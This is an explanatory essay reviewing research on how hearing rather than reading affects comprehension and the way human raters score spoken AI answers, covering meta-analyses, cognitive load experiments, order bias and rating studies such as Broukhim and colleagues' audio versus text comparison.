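Whether a listener can catch an error from the gist alone depends on the details. "Three hundred tablets a day" is a wrong quantity, but anyone who remembers the gist will know that it is absurd. A missing "not" may also be obvious if it leaves dangerous advice, such as driving after taking a sedative. But "with food" and "without food" sound equally sensible, so the listener has to remember which one the answer said.

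The tablet answer from earlier allows "no more than three tablets in 24 hours" and later recommends "one tablet every six hours". It is hard to fault from its gist, because both instructions amount to taking a few tablets a day, spread out. A listener who remembers only that much may think the answer was consistent and careful.

The 480 words between the two instructions contain about 700 syllables, more than four times the longest gap Sachs tested. That alone needn't make the listener forget the limit, because "three" is part of the meaning and Sachs's listeners remembered meanings well. Other numbers in between could do more harm. If the answer also says to wait two hours after a meal and see a doctor after four days, the listener has several small numbers to choose from when she tries to recall the limit.

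Remembering "three" may still not be enough, because nothing prompts her to turn the schedule into a daily total. A six-hour schedule sounds normal for a medicine, much as Moses sounds normal in a question about the Ark. If the assistant had said "four tablets a day", she could have compared it with the limit directly.

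## When listening is harder than reading

*Listening Ears or Reading Eyes* (2022), a meta-analysis by the educational psychologist Virginia Clinton-Lisell in the *Review of Educational Research*, found no reliable overall difference in comprehension between listeners and readers, even though listeners soon lose the exact wording and cannot go back to it. The meta-analysis combined 46 studies in which a total of 4,687 people read or heard passages and answered questions about them. Readers did better under some conditions, however, and a few of these resemble judging a long AI answer.

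### What the average covers

Clinton-Lisell expressed the difference between readers and listeners as Hedges' g. This is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction because small studies tend to exaggerate differences:

g = J × (readers' average − listeners' average) / SD, where J = 1 − 3 / (4N − 9)

SD is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups, and N is the total number of people. With 40 people, J is 0.98, so the correction hardly matters. A positive g means readers did better. The table converts her results into points on an imaginary test with a standard deviation of 15 points, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

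| Comparison | g | Readers' lead | Share of listeners the average reader beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.07 | 1 point | 53% |
| Readers set their own pace | 0.13 | 2 points | 55% |
| Questions that need an inference | 0.36 | 5 points | 64% |
| Literal questions | −0.01 | none | 50% |

Reading had no reliable advantage when the experimenters set the pace for both groups, as Clinton-Lisell (2023) notes in *Does Reading while Listening to Text Improve Comprehension Compared to Reading Only?* None of the studies let listeners control the pace. Reading's small lead in the second row may therefore come from readers being able to slow down and reread, and listeners with a replay button might close the gap.

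The result for inference matters more here because raters have to make inferences to check whether an answer contradicts itself. For the tablet answer, a literal question would be "What is the daily limit?", while an inference question would be "Does the schedule keep to the limit?" The lead of 0.36 is modest but the largest in the table.

Other studies suggest that listeners can have trouble with plain facts as well as with inference. Lehmann and Seufert (2018), in *Can Music Foster Learning*, gave 108 German school students a 200-word rhymed text about Henry VIII, which they read, heard spoken or heard sung. Readers did far better than those who heard it spoken on questions about details, such as the name of Henry's first wife, with a difference of 0.97 standard deviations. Some of this difference came from extra time, since readers had 6 minutes 32 seconds and the spoken recording lasted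 4 minutes 36 seconds. Still, the result fits Hildyard and Olson's conclusion that readers retain more incidental detail, but not a meta-analytic difference of zero on literal questions.

Clinton-Lisell's average covers only competent readers, according to Tech & Learning's *Listen Without Guilt*, and it includes studies of fiction as well as factual texts. Mar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, combined data from more than 33,000 participants and found that people understood and recalled stories better than essays. Most AI answers that need checking are closer to essays, so results from stories may overstate how well listeners understand and remember them.

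### How many things must be held together

Psychologists who study teaching call the main problem with long spoken explanations the transient information effect. People learn less when speech, which vanishes as they hear it, replaces text that stays in front of them. Cognitive load theory explains this effect by predicting that material is harder to learn when working memory must handle more of it at once.

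Leahy and Sweller (2015), in *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information*, measure cognitive load by the number of elements, the pieces of information a person has to relate to one another. Learning that the curved lines on a map are called contours involves two elements, the word and the lines. Calculating the steepness of a slope involves many more, because the learner has to find two heights and a distance on the map and put each in the right place in a formula. With printed instructions, she can work out the first half while ignoring the second, but spoken instructions continue whether or not she has finished the first half.

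In the tablet answer, a listener can understand "take it with food" almost independently of the rest. Checking the schedule against the limit means keeping four elements in mind: the limit, the interval, the hours in a day and the daily total. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a long answer may consist of independent tips and a short one may contain a complicated condition. The number of elements also depends on what the listener already knows. A pharmacist who hears "every six hours" probably thinks "four a day" without calculating, so she has fewer elements to keep in mind.

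*Strategies to reduce the negative effects of spoken explanatory text* (Singh, Marcus and Ayres, 2016) tested the idea with questions that required students to combine different amounts of information. In the first experiment, 46 boys aged 15 and 16 at a Sydney school studied an explanation of booms and recessions. The text was just under 300 words long and divided into eight parts of two to four sentences. One group read it, another heard a 130-second recording, and a third heard the same recording with a five-second pause after each part. Listeners could not stop or rewind. Every group had two 170-second sessions with the material, separated by a one-minute break.

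The boys then answered eight questions that each drew on one part of the text, and four that required combining several parts. For example, to explain what happens to consumer confidence while an economy expands, they needed information from five of the eight parts. In a second experiment, 79 boys read or heard the same text twice, for 130 seconds each time, and about half of them also had a diagram.

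| Group | Questions on one part | Questions joining several parts |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: text | 71.5% | 56.3% |
| Experiment 1: speech | 65.9% | 35.8% |
| Experiment 1: speech with pauses | 62.7% | 28.6% |
| Experiment 2: text | 67.2% | 40.2% |
| Experiment 2: speech | 68.8% | 18.6% |
| Experiment 2: text and diagram | 82.7% | 50.5% |
| Experiment 2: speech and diagram | 69.3% | 33.3% |

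The differences between readers and listeners were too small to be reliable on questions about one part, but readers did much better in both experiments on questions that joined several parts. The diagram helped both readers and listeners with these questions, but readers still did better. The pauses did not help, although they had in an earlier study by the same research group on how a bill becomes law.

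This is the best evidence here that listening makes it harder to connect distant parts of an explanation, but there are reasons for caution. Each group had only 14 to 21 boys. The joining questions were also harder than the others, so perhaps listening is a handicap on any hard question. And in the first experiment, the groups did not differ reliably on a long essay question that also required them to combine information.

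A fluent reader in the first experiment could also have read the text twice in each study period, since it takes about 75 seconds at the average adult reading speed. Singh and colleagues did not record whether the boys reread anything. If the boys did, the experiment compared several readings with two hearings, which is similar to comparing a rater who has a transcript with one who has only a recording. A rater who hears the answer only once is worse off than any of these boys.

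### Health information in a synthetic voice

*Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the conditions of a spoken AI answer. In this study, 274 online workers read health texts from several sources, and 213 others listened to them in a synthetic male voice. After each text, the workers answered four questions about it, rated its difficulty and wrote down what they remembered.

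Readers answered more questions correctly than listeners for every source. With patient instructions from hospitals and clinics, readers got 86% right and listeners 66%. With articles from the health website WebMD, the scores were 75% and 55%. These texts were long, and the average set of patient instructions would take more than six minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute. But length doesn't fully explain the gap. Summaries written for the public and technical texts from a medical journal were about equally short, averaging 205 and 237 words, yet readers outscored listeners by 3 points on the summaries and 18 on the technical texts.

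Listeners did not always notice the difficulty. They rated the summaries and the journal texts as harder than readers did, but their ratings of the patient instructions and the WebMD articles were not reliably different from readers' ratings, even though they scored 20 points lower on those texts. Apparently, someone can listen to several minutes of plain, friendly medical speech, find it easy, and still miss much of it.

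The exact size of these gaps is doubtful. The study's scores by home language don't fit the overall figures, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. Listeners who spoke only English at home reportedly averaged 28%. They made up more than three quarters of the listeners, yet listeners as a whole scored between 55% and 69%, depending on the source.

### Speech that goes with a picture

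In one well-known case, called the instructional modality effect, people often learn more from a lesson with a diagram if they hear the accompanying words than if they read them. The usual explanation is that a reader has to keep looking back and forth between the diagram and the words, while a listener can look at the diagram as she listens and divide the work between the parts of working memory that handle images and speech.

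This effect shares little with the auditory recency advantage except the word "modality". It concerns what people can do after a lesson, such as solve a problem, and depends on having something to look at, while the auditory recency advantage concerns only recall of the end of a list. Leahy, Chandler and Sweller (2003), in *When Auditory Presentations Should and Should not be a Component*, found that speech helped when people needed both the picture and the words to understand either.

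The advantage can disappear or reverse when the speech is long. Leahy and Sweller showed this in two experiments that taught 14- and 15-year-old boys to read contour maps. All the boys watched slides for about 11 minutes, with some reading the explanations on the slides and others hearing them. Both groups saw the formulas on the screen. The experimenters also varied how much explanation came at once. The scores are out of 10.

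| Explanation | Words per slide | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, long | 52 | 2.57 | 5.05 |
| Experiment 1, short | 15 | 5.55 | 5.50 |
| Experiment 2, long | 52 | 4.08 | 5.18 |
| Experiment 2, short | 13 | 7.53 | 5.52 |

Speech did reliably worse than text with the long explanations in the first experiment, and reliably better with the short ones in the second. The other two differences could be due to chance. Leahy and Sweller argue that the short explanations in the first experiment were still too long for speech to help. That may be right, but they cut the average length by only two words for the second experiment, and the boys in that experiment came from a different school with better results in national tests. The general pattern, that longer explanations reduce learning more with speech than with text, is more convincing than any exact limit.

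In spoken evaluation, a short comment on a map or chart may therefore be easier to judge by ear than a written caption. Voice assistants without a screen don't get this benefit. Lehmann and Seufert suggest that short texts without pictures are also easier to learn by ear, because of an echo of the last words. That echo seems unlikely to help much with understanding a whole passage.

### When the words are hard to make out

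The experiments so far mostly used clear recordings. In a noisy kitchen or car, or over a poor phone line, a listener also has to work out what the words are. An unfamiliar accent, a second language or hearing loss can have the same effect. Even if she gets every word right, the effort leaves her less capacity to remember what she heard.

In *Hearing loss and perceptual effort* (2005), McCoy, Tun and colleagues played a series of words to older adults, some with good hearing and others with mild to moderate hearing loss. The series stopped without warning, and the listeners then recalled the last three words. Both groups recalled the final word almost perfectly, so they could evidently make out the words, but the people with hearing loss recalled fewer of the two words before it. The study tested memory for lists, and context would make many words in a real answer easier to recognise. Even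 so, asking a rater whether she could hear the answer is not enough, because she may truthfully say yes and still remember less of it than someone with good hearing.

Second-language listeners face a similar problem, because the sound fades while they are still identifying the words, whereas a reader can look back. This disadvantage seems to shrink with practice. In *Converging Development of English as Foreign Language Listening and Reading Comprehension Skills*, Spoden and colleagues found that German students' listening and reading skills in English converged during secondary school. An editorial, *Frontiers in Language Assessment and Testing*, reports their conclusion that by the end of school, whether students heard or read the English mattered less for their test scores. However, these were language tests, and a student who does well on one may still struggle to compare two spoken claims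 about insurance.

Noise affects readers too. In *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes*, Steindorf, Pink and colleagues (2023) had 175 people spend 33 minutes reading or listening to most of a Sherlock Holmes story. The researchers added noise for half of each group, with a hiss over the voice for listeners and a grainy pattern behind the print for readers. Readers saw about 29 words at a time, for as long as the narrator took to say them. At 18 points, the researchers asked people whether they were thinking about the story or about something else.

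| | Read, no noise | Read, noise | Heard, no noise | Heard, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of something else | 15.8% | 21.5% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
| Factual questions right, out of 12 | 9.98 | 8.65 | 9.07 | 7.74 |
| Inference questions right, out of 2 | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.13 |

Noise made people's minds wander more, and readers and listeners both answered 1.33 fewer factual questions correctly. Listeners' minds wandered somewhat more than readers', but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers did reliably better than listeners on the factual questions, but the difference on inference questions was not statistically significant. This is the reverse of the pattern in the 46-study meta-analysis, although with only two inference questions the test could easily have missed a real difference.

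Steindorf and colleagues suggest that inattention harms listeners more because readers who notice their minds wandering can reread the sentence. Their data support this only weakly, since the readers' advantage on factual questions hardly changed when they accounted for whether people were paying attention at the relevant moment. They also point out that the narrator's pace was slow for readers, who may have had time to reread each piece even if their minds had not wandered.

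In *The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander*, Varao Sousa, Carriere and Smilek (2013) had each participant read one passage silently, read another aloud and listen to a third. Listening produced the most mind wandering, the worst memory for the passage and the least interest in it. So listeners' minds may wander more than readers' do, but the evidence is divided.

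Outside the laboratory, people often choose speech because they are busy with something else. Clinton-Lisell told Tech & Learning that students could listen to course materials while driving or doing chores. That is a good reason to offer audio to students who otherwise wouldn't study at all, but listening while doing something else is a poor way to check an answer. A reader who is interrupted can find her place again, but a listener who is distracted while cooking will miss a sentence and may not know that it contained a condition.

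### Help from the voice, and people who listen better

Speech has prosody, which print lacks, to show which words belong together and which ones matter. Someone who reads "When the nurse called the doctor was already there" may briefly think that the nurse called the doctor. A speaker who pauses after "called" prevents the mistake. Clinton-Lisell mentions tone and pausing as a possible benefit of hearing a text while reading it.

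A synthetic voice helps only if it pauses and stresses words in the right places. Ahmed and colleagues left their voice at its default settings, so a more expressive one might have narrowed the gap. Older studies found that people learned better from human voices than from computer ones, but Clinton-Lisell notes that newer synthetic voices may have reduced or removed that difference. Even with good prosody, listeners still have to remember a number once the voice has moved on.

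For some people, reading is harder than listening. Word recognition limits young children's understanding of a text more than anything else does, according to *Are working memory and behavioral attention equally important*. The same can be true of adults with dyslexia. Georgiou, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of comprehension deficits in students with dyslexia*, combined 76 studies and found that people with dyslexia scored lower on reading comprehension than others of the same age (g = 1.43). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with dyslexia understands less of a text than about 92% of her peers. Listening spares her the work of decoding print, but it may not put her level with other listeners, because the same analysis found that people with dyslexia also did worse on listening comprehension. Adding audio to the text does not always help either.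 In *The effect of audio-support on strategy, time, and performance on reading comprehension*, it made no reliable difference to how well secondary school students with or without dyslexia understood the text.

Blind people who use screen readers, programs that speak the text on a screen, get a lot of practice at listening, and many of them can follow speech much faster than ordinary conversation. A company that tested only sighted raters could easily underestimate how well blind users follow speech. But screen readers let them stop, go back a line or hear a word again, so their skill doesn't show how much they would remember of an answer they heard only once.

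These differences matter when a developer compares raters who listen with raters who read. If the listening group includes more people with hearing loss, or the reading group more people with dyslexia, the results will partly reflect who was in each group. The developer can avoid much of this problem by having the same people judge some answers by ear and others in print.

The table compares listening with reading in each situation. All the evidence is about comprehension or learning, not ratings of AI answers.

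| Condition | Listening compared with reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Literal questions about a passage | Equal on average, but worse in some studies | The 46-study meta-analysis; Lehmann and Seufert; Steindorf and colleagues |
| Experimenter sets the pace for both | No reliable difference on average | Clinton-Lisell |
| Reader sets her own pace, listener cannot | Slightly worse | Clinton-Lisell |
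| Questions that need an inference | Worse on average, but no reliable difference in one later experiment | The 46-study meta-analysis; Steindorf and colleagues |
| Questions about one part of an explanation | No reliable difference | Singh and colleagues |
| Questions that join several parts | Clearly worse | Singh and colleagues |
| Very short explanation of a map | Better in one of two experiments | Leahy and Sweller |
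| Long explanation of a map | Worse in one of two experiments | Leahy and Sweller |
| Health information in a synthetic voice | Worse, by 3 to 20 points | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Noise over the voice or behind the print | Both suffer about equally | Steindorf and colleagues |
| Listener has dyslexia | Probably better for some, with no direct comparison here | Georgiou and colleagues |

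## How ratings differ when answers are heard instead of read

A rater who misses part of a spoken answer might rate it lower because it was hard to follow, or higher because she missed its faults. Comprehension tests can't show which is more likely, so researchers have to ask people to rate the same answers in spoken and written form. Cho and colleagues did this in a small survey in 2024, and Broukhim and colleagues did it in a larger and more careful experiment in 2026. Both found that listening changes ratings, but neither tested what the raters remembered, and most of the changes have plausible explanations other than forgetting.

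### One hundred pairs of answers

Broukhim and colleagues took 100 prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries chatted with 21 AI models and rated the replies. Each prompt came with two answers. They picked a quarter of the prompts because the two answers differed in length by at least 449 characters. A text-to-speech program read all 200 answers in the same neutral female voice, and the researchers replaced any recordings that had glitches or mispronunciations.

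The study recruited 106 people in the United States and assigned half at random to listen and half to read. Everyone began with a test pair in which one answer was nonsense. Twelve people preferred the nonsense and were excluded, which left 46 listeners and 48 readers. About nine people in each group judged each answer. Participants scored both answers in a pair from 1 to 100, then named a winner or declared a tie. If the prompt came from the middle of a conversation, both groups saw the earlier part as text.

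The listeners and readers rated identical words, so any difference in their ratings must come from hearing or reading them, from chance, or from differences between the two groups. The readers were somewhat older, and 60% of them had a degree, compared with 44% of the listeners. Adjusting for education did not change the results.

| | Listeners | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between preferred and rejected answer | 27.9 points | 41.7 points |
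| Median gap | 20 points | 34 points |
| Average gap when the rater declared a tie | 3.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Rise in score for an answer one standard deviation longer | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Time per pair | 136 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Length of session | 47 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Reported difficulty, out of 5 | 2.50 | 2.45 |

### Smaller gaps and less reward for length

Even when they said one answer was better, listeners scored the two answers closer together than readers did. Forgetting could cause this, because two answers seem more alike to someone who remembers few details of either. Hearing both in the same flat voice could have the same effect.

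Whatever the cause, the smaller gap matters to developers who turn scores into preference data. A developer who kept only pairs whose scores differ by at least 30 points would keep more than half of the readers' decisions but fewer than half of the listeners'. Broukhim and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off separately for audio.

Longer answers got higher scores from both readers and listeners, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers, a difference that was only just statistically significant. One explanation that doesn't depend on forgetting is that readers can see at a glance that an answer is longer and take that as a sign of thoroughness, while listeners have to sit through the extra words.

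The listeners also gave higher scores overall, about 7 points above those in PRISM, which came from the people who had held the original conversations. The readers' scores almost matched those in PRISM. When the researchers had three AI systems rate the same answers, these scored the spoken versions about 7 to 14 points higher than the written ones. Human forgetting can't explain the AI systems' higher scores, so something about the spoken form itself may raise scores. Listeners might also be more lenient because they have forgotten some of the faults.

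Listeners took nearly twice as long over each pair but didn't find the task any harder. Their reported difficulty is weak evidence that they were coping with the memory load, because people can understand less without finding a task harder. In Kasper and Morris's *The Effect of Presentation Media on Recipient Performance in Text-based Information Systems*, 24 business faculty members and graduate students understood messages better when they read them than when they heard them, yet perceived no difference in difficulty. Ahmed and colleagues' listeners rated some health texts no harder than readers did, but got far fewer questions right.

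The answers were also short. The 136 seconds covered both answers, any replays and the rating, so the average answer must have lasted less than 68 seconds. Answers this short put little strain on memory compared with the four-minute tablet answer, and the experiment can't show how people would rate four-minute answers.

Listeners could replay the answers, which would have reduced the strain on their memory further, but they went back to the first answer after hearing the second in only 214 of 920 audio trials (23.3%). In the rest, they compared the second answer with what they remembered of the first.

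### Changing the voice

Broukhim and colleagues tested whether the flat voice explained the smaller gaps by having new groups of 15 to 17 people listen to 30 of the 100 pairs in one of three other voices. In a second test, which used a partly different set of 30 pairs, listeners heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers. One group heard everything in a single voice, and another heard the user and the assistant in different voices.

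| | Average gap between preferred and rejected answer |
|---|---|
| **First set of 30 pairs** | |
| Read | 41.4 |
| Heard, original voice | 29.3 |
| Heard, male voice | 28.1 |
| Heard, second female voice | 26.1 |
| Heard, most expressive voice | 36.7 |
| **Second set of 30 pairs** | |
| Read | 31.9 |
| Heard, earlier conversation on screen | 19.0 |
| Heard, earlier conversation in one voice | 16.5 |
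| Heard, earlier conversation in two voices | 29.1 |

The most expressive voice closed about 61% of the gap between listeners' and readers' ratings, although the improvement over the original voice could be due to chance. It also spoke faster, at 200 words a minute compared with the original's 158, so raters had less time to forget the first answer. Speed probably isn't the whole explanation, since the gap was also slightly smaller with the slowest voice, which spoke at 131 words a minute.

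The results of the second test are harder to explain by memory. If memory were the main problem, the listeners who heard the earlier conversation should have had the smallest gaps, because they had more speech to take in before they judged the answers. But with two voices, their gap was nearly as wide as the readers'. With one voice it stayed small, but 10 of the 22 people in that group gave nearly all the answers similar scores, which suggests they weren't trying very hard. Among the slower half of the group, the gap was 19.6, about the same as for listeners who had the conversation on screen.

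These groups are small, but together they suggest that a good part of the difference comes from the monotony of a single neutral voice. Some of the difference remained with most of the voices, and memory may contribute to what remained.

Audio quality also seemed to influence how listeners judged content. They scored an answer 7.8 points higher when they rated its audio quality one standard deviation higher. Liking an answer may also lead people to rate its audio quality more generously.

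### Why 53% agreement proves little

Listeners and readers, as groups, scored the same answer higher on only 53% of prompts, close to the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. This is weaker evidence than it seems that hearing an answer changes what people prefer, because many of the pairs had close scores, and the winner of a close pair can change whenever different people do the rating.

To interpret the 53%, we need to know how often two groups of readers, or two groups of listeners, would agree with each other. On the 30-prompt subsets, Broukhim and colleagues randomly split the raters in a single condition into halves, and the halves agreed on the winner only about 55% of the time. Across all the prompts, a single rater's scores picked the same winner as the group's average only about 60% of the time, even though that average included the rater's own scores.

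The 55% figure slightly understates how often two full groups would agree, because average scores from half a group are noisier. If the differences between the answers' average scores follow a bell curve, 55% agreement between halves implies about 59% agreement between full groups. The 53% agreement between listeners and readers is based on 100 prompts, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way, which includes 59%. Listeners and readers might therefore have agreed about this often even if listening had changed nobody's preferences.

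Agreement rose when the researchers counted only prompts on which both groups had a clear favourite, as expected if most of the disagreement came from prompts where preferences were nearly even.

The scores themselves are better evidence of a real difference, because they record how much each rater preferred one answer to another. In one statistical model of the scores, hearing the answers had the same effect on every prompt. A second model, in which the effect could vary from prompt to prompt, fitted substantially better. It implied that listening can shift preferences by nearly half a standard deviation in either direction, depending on the prompt. Raters therefore do seem to like some answers better when they hear them and others better when they read them, but the reason isn't clear from the model.

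Listeners and readers picked different winners on 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the other prompts. Random noise alone should produce at most about 50% disagreement, so the 68% is a hint that listening reversed some preferences, although with 40 prompts it could still be luck. Listeners are unlikely to have forgotten the earlier conversation, because it was on their screen.

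### Fish facts, a wrestling story and stray dialogue

Broukhim and colleagues describe the three prompts on which listeners and readers disagreed most. The groups preferred different answers each time.

| Prompt | Answer | Listeners' score | Readers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interesting fact about fish | Three facts | 58.2 | 82.2 |
| | One fact | 90.7 | 47.8 |
| A six-month wrestling story | Complete story | 72.6 | 72.9 |
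| | Richer story that breaks off | 90.1 | 44.9 |
| Something lighter to watch | Normal recommendation | 75.2 | 66.4 |
| | Recommendation followed by stray dialogue | 33.7 | 68.4 |

In the first case, the user asked for "an interesting fact about fishes". Readers liked getting three, but one listener complained that the longer answer "went off course" by giving three facts when the user had asked for one. That listener remembered how many facts there were and thought two were unnecessary, so this looks like a difference in taste or patience.

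The disagreement over the wrestling story is the one most likely to reflect a memory limit. The user wanted a six-month story arc. One answer told a livelier story but crowned the champion after three months and stopped in the middle. A listener has to keep track of the months through 72 seconds of narration to notice this, while a reader can quickly check them in the text. Listeners and readers gave the complete story almost the same score, so their disagreement came almost entirely from the faulty one, as would be expected if the listeners had missed its fault.

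However, at least one listener noticed something wrong, reporting "glitch sounds" in the faulty story while still calling it much better. Listeners may have noticed that the story broke off and not cared, because a lively story is more fun to hear than a tidy outline. The ratings can't show whether this happened, but asking listeners how many months the story covered would have helped.

In the third case, by contrast, listeners were harsher than readers. The answer made a sensible recommendation of something to watch, then continued with an invented extension of the conversation. Readers dismissed the addition as "extra junk" and scored the answer slightly above its rival, while listeners marked it down severely. Forgetting can't explain the listeners' harsher scores. They couldn't skip the invented dialogue, and because it came at the end of the answer, it would have been fresh in their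 minds when they gave their scores.

These three cases are the most extreme of 100, and only about nine people in each group judged each answer, so a repeat with new raters would probably find smaller differences. Still, the cases show that listeners and readers can pick different winners when listeners miss a fault, when they notice it more than readers do, or when they want something different from an answer.

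### An earlier survey of length and clarity

Cho and colleagues asked about separate qualities instead of an overall score, so their survey gives a better idea of what listeners dislike. They had GPT-4 answer 80 prompts that someone might ask a voice assistant, such as "How do I start running?" Three raters judged each answer as text and three judged it as speech. Every rater did the task both ways, in random order, so a difference between the two forms could not come from one group having stricter raters. Listeners saw the questions about an answer only after hearing all of it.

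The raters judged each answer on six qualities, and the researchers scored each quality from 0 to 2. For length and amount of information, too much scored as low as too little.

| Quality | Read | Heard | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 | No |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 | No |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 | No |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 | Yes |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 | Yes |
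| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 | Yes |

Ratings for length dropped the most, by 0.26, which is equivalent to 26 raters in 100 marking the answer one step lower. Ratings for ease of understanding fell only slightly, equivalent to 7 raters in 100 marking it one step lower. When raters gave a low mark for length, 90% of the time they said the answer was too long. When they gave a low mark for information, 87.5% of the time they said there was too much.

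Limited memory could explain all three drops, because a long, detailed answer is harder to keep in mind. But a busy listener with an excellent memory might also complain about length, since listening takes longer than reading and doesn't allow skimming. Whether or not memory is the reason, the survey supports giving people shorter spoken answers, as Cho and colleagues went on to do by adjusting prompts and training.

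GPT-4's answers to these everyday questions got nearly perfect marks for correctness whether raters heard or read them. These scores don't show that people can check facts just as well by ear, because a rater who marked every answer correct without checking would have produced almost the same score. To learn whether listeners miss errors, researchers would have to use answers that contain some.

The survey is compatible with the finding by Broukhim and colleagues that listeners gave longer answers slightly higher scores. A longer answer often contains more useful material, which raises its overall score even if the rater would have preferred that material in fewer words. In both studies, listeners were less favourable to length than readers were.

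### Favouring the second answer

Broukhim and colleagues also found order bias, a shift in judgment caused by an answer's position. They varied which answer came first, and the second scored 2.6 points higher on average. With audio, one possible explanation is the auditory recency advantage, as raters may have favoured the second answer because they remembered it better.

That explanation doesn't fit, because silent readers don't have this advantage and still favoured the second answer. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups, and in both 30-prompt subsets the order effect was if anything larger for the readers. Readers could also look back at the first answer whenever they liked, so plain forgetting is not a very convincing explanation either.

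A bias of 2.6 points rarely matters when one answer is clearly better, but it can decide a close comparison. Listeners' comparisons tended to be closer than readers', with a median gap of 20 points between winner and loser. Varying the order cancels out the bias over many raters, but it also makes them disagree more, since some hear one answer last and some hear the other. Researchers can use the scores to estimate the bias and subtract it, but if a rater only names a winner, they can't tell afterwards whether the order changed her choice.

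Scale AI's public voice ranking always plays answer A first, so a model whose answers play second more often than its rivals' could gain votes because of the order rather than the quality of its answers.

### Options read out over the telephone

Survey researchers have met a similar problem, because people's answers to a multiple-choice question can depend on the order of the choices. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, predicted that people would favour early options when they read the choices and late options when they hear them. Someone reading a printed card thinks hardest about the first few options and often settles for the first acceptable one. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts the listener's thinking about the previous one, leaving the most time to think about the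 last.

Their own experiment tested only lists that people read on a card. In a 1984 national survey, people chose the three most desirable qualities in a child from a list of 13. Two thirds saw the list in its usual order and the rest saw it reversed. When "has good manners" came first, 26.4% of people chose it, compared with 10.1% when it came last. The share choosing honesty fell from 65.7% to 48.4% when it moved from third place to third from the end.

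The evidence about spoken options was unclear for some time. *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) described many apparently inconsistent findings. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) reported a much larger test, which combined 548 experiments from telephone surveys that the polling company Gallup ran between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, which a random half of the people heard in one order and the other half heard in reverse.

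On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when it came last. The last option had a statistically significant advantage in about 19% of the experiments, and the first option had one in fewer than 2%. The advantage of coming last was larger when the question was hard to understand or the options were full sentences instead of single words. It was also larger among people who had not been to college (2.6 to 2.9 points) than among those who had (0.6 points).

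Memory is unlikely to be the main cause, because most people can remember two short options for a few seconds. The effect also depended on when people started thinking about their answer. It was about 1.5 points smaller when the question sounded complete before the options came, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?", than when people were told to wait for all the options. The first wording lets people start forming an opinion earlier, but they have to remember the same options.

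Working memory declines in later life, so age provides another test. People aged 65 and over showed no stronger preference for the last option than younger people did. However, complicated wording increased this preference more than twice as much in the older group, so memory may still matter when a question is hard to follow.

The surveys show that people who hear alternatives often favour the last one for reasons other than forgetting the first. The surveys don't fully explain the ratings of AI answers, since under Krosnick and Alwin's theory, readers should favour early options. The survey readers scanned a whole list at once, while the readers in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment judged two answers shown one after the other. This order of presentation may matter more than whether people hear or read the answers.

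The survey options were also no longer than about a sentence. If the effect keeps growing as options get longer and harder, it could be considerably larger for two four-minute answers, but results from such short options aren't enough to assume that.

### Hard messages on paper and on tape

Research on persuasion used longer speech, closer in length to a long AI answer. In *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, Chaiken (1975) gave 252 students background on a dispute over an unpaid Christmas bonus, then a law student's seven-minute argument that the company owed its workers nothing. Some students read the argument, some heard it and some watched it on video.

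The argument came in an easy and a hard version of about 955 words each. Both contained the same points, but the hard version's sentences averaged 30 words instead of 20, and it used more obscure words, such as "accretion" instead of "increase" for a rise in wages.

The easy version was most persuasive on video, then audio, then in writing. The hard version was most persuasive in writing and least persuasive on audio. Chaiken and Alice Eagly reported the same pattern in 1976. According to Stiff and Mongeau's summary of that work in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (2016), people understood the easy version equally well in every form but understood the hard one best in writing.

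Chaiken explained the result by dividing persuasion into two steps: taking in an argument and then accepting it. A speaker's voice and manner may help with acceptance, but this makes little difference if listeners couldn't follow the argument. Readers had seven minutes for a text that takes about four minutes to read at an average speed, so they could go back over difficult sentences.

If ratings of AI answers follow the same pattern, people should rate complicated answers lower when they hear them than when they read them, and simple answers higher. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that listeners don't just accept arguments they can't follow. Wrong answers in plain, friendly language are more worrying, because listeners could easily follow them and might find them more convincing than readers would.

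Chaiken's students, however, were giving their opinion about a bonus, and she did not test whether they could spot a bad argument. Approval can also drop for reasons other than poor memory or understanding. In earlier experiments by Eagly, messages that were hard to understand displeased people, and she concluded that this displeasure made them less willing to agree.

The order of listening and reading may matter too. In *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 483 people listened to an AI-generated podcast and looked through a page of search results on a disputed question, such as whether obesity is a disease. Those who heard the podcast first changed their opinions more than those who began with the search results. The experiment measured opinion changes, so it doesn't show which material people remembered or thought was better.

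Listeners may also give more weight to the person who seems to be speaking. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, female college students heard or read an advertisement for a mobile phone after learning something good or bad about its source. The source's likability had more influence on those who heard the advertisement, and its expertise had more influence on those who read it. The comments that raters wrote for Broukhim and colleagues may reflect a similar difference, since listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", while readers more often mentioned "detail". A pleasant voice could therefore raise a spoken answer's rating even if the rater remembers every word.

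## Can a listener check a long or complex answer?

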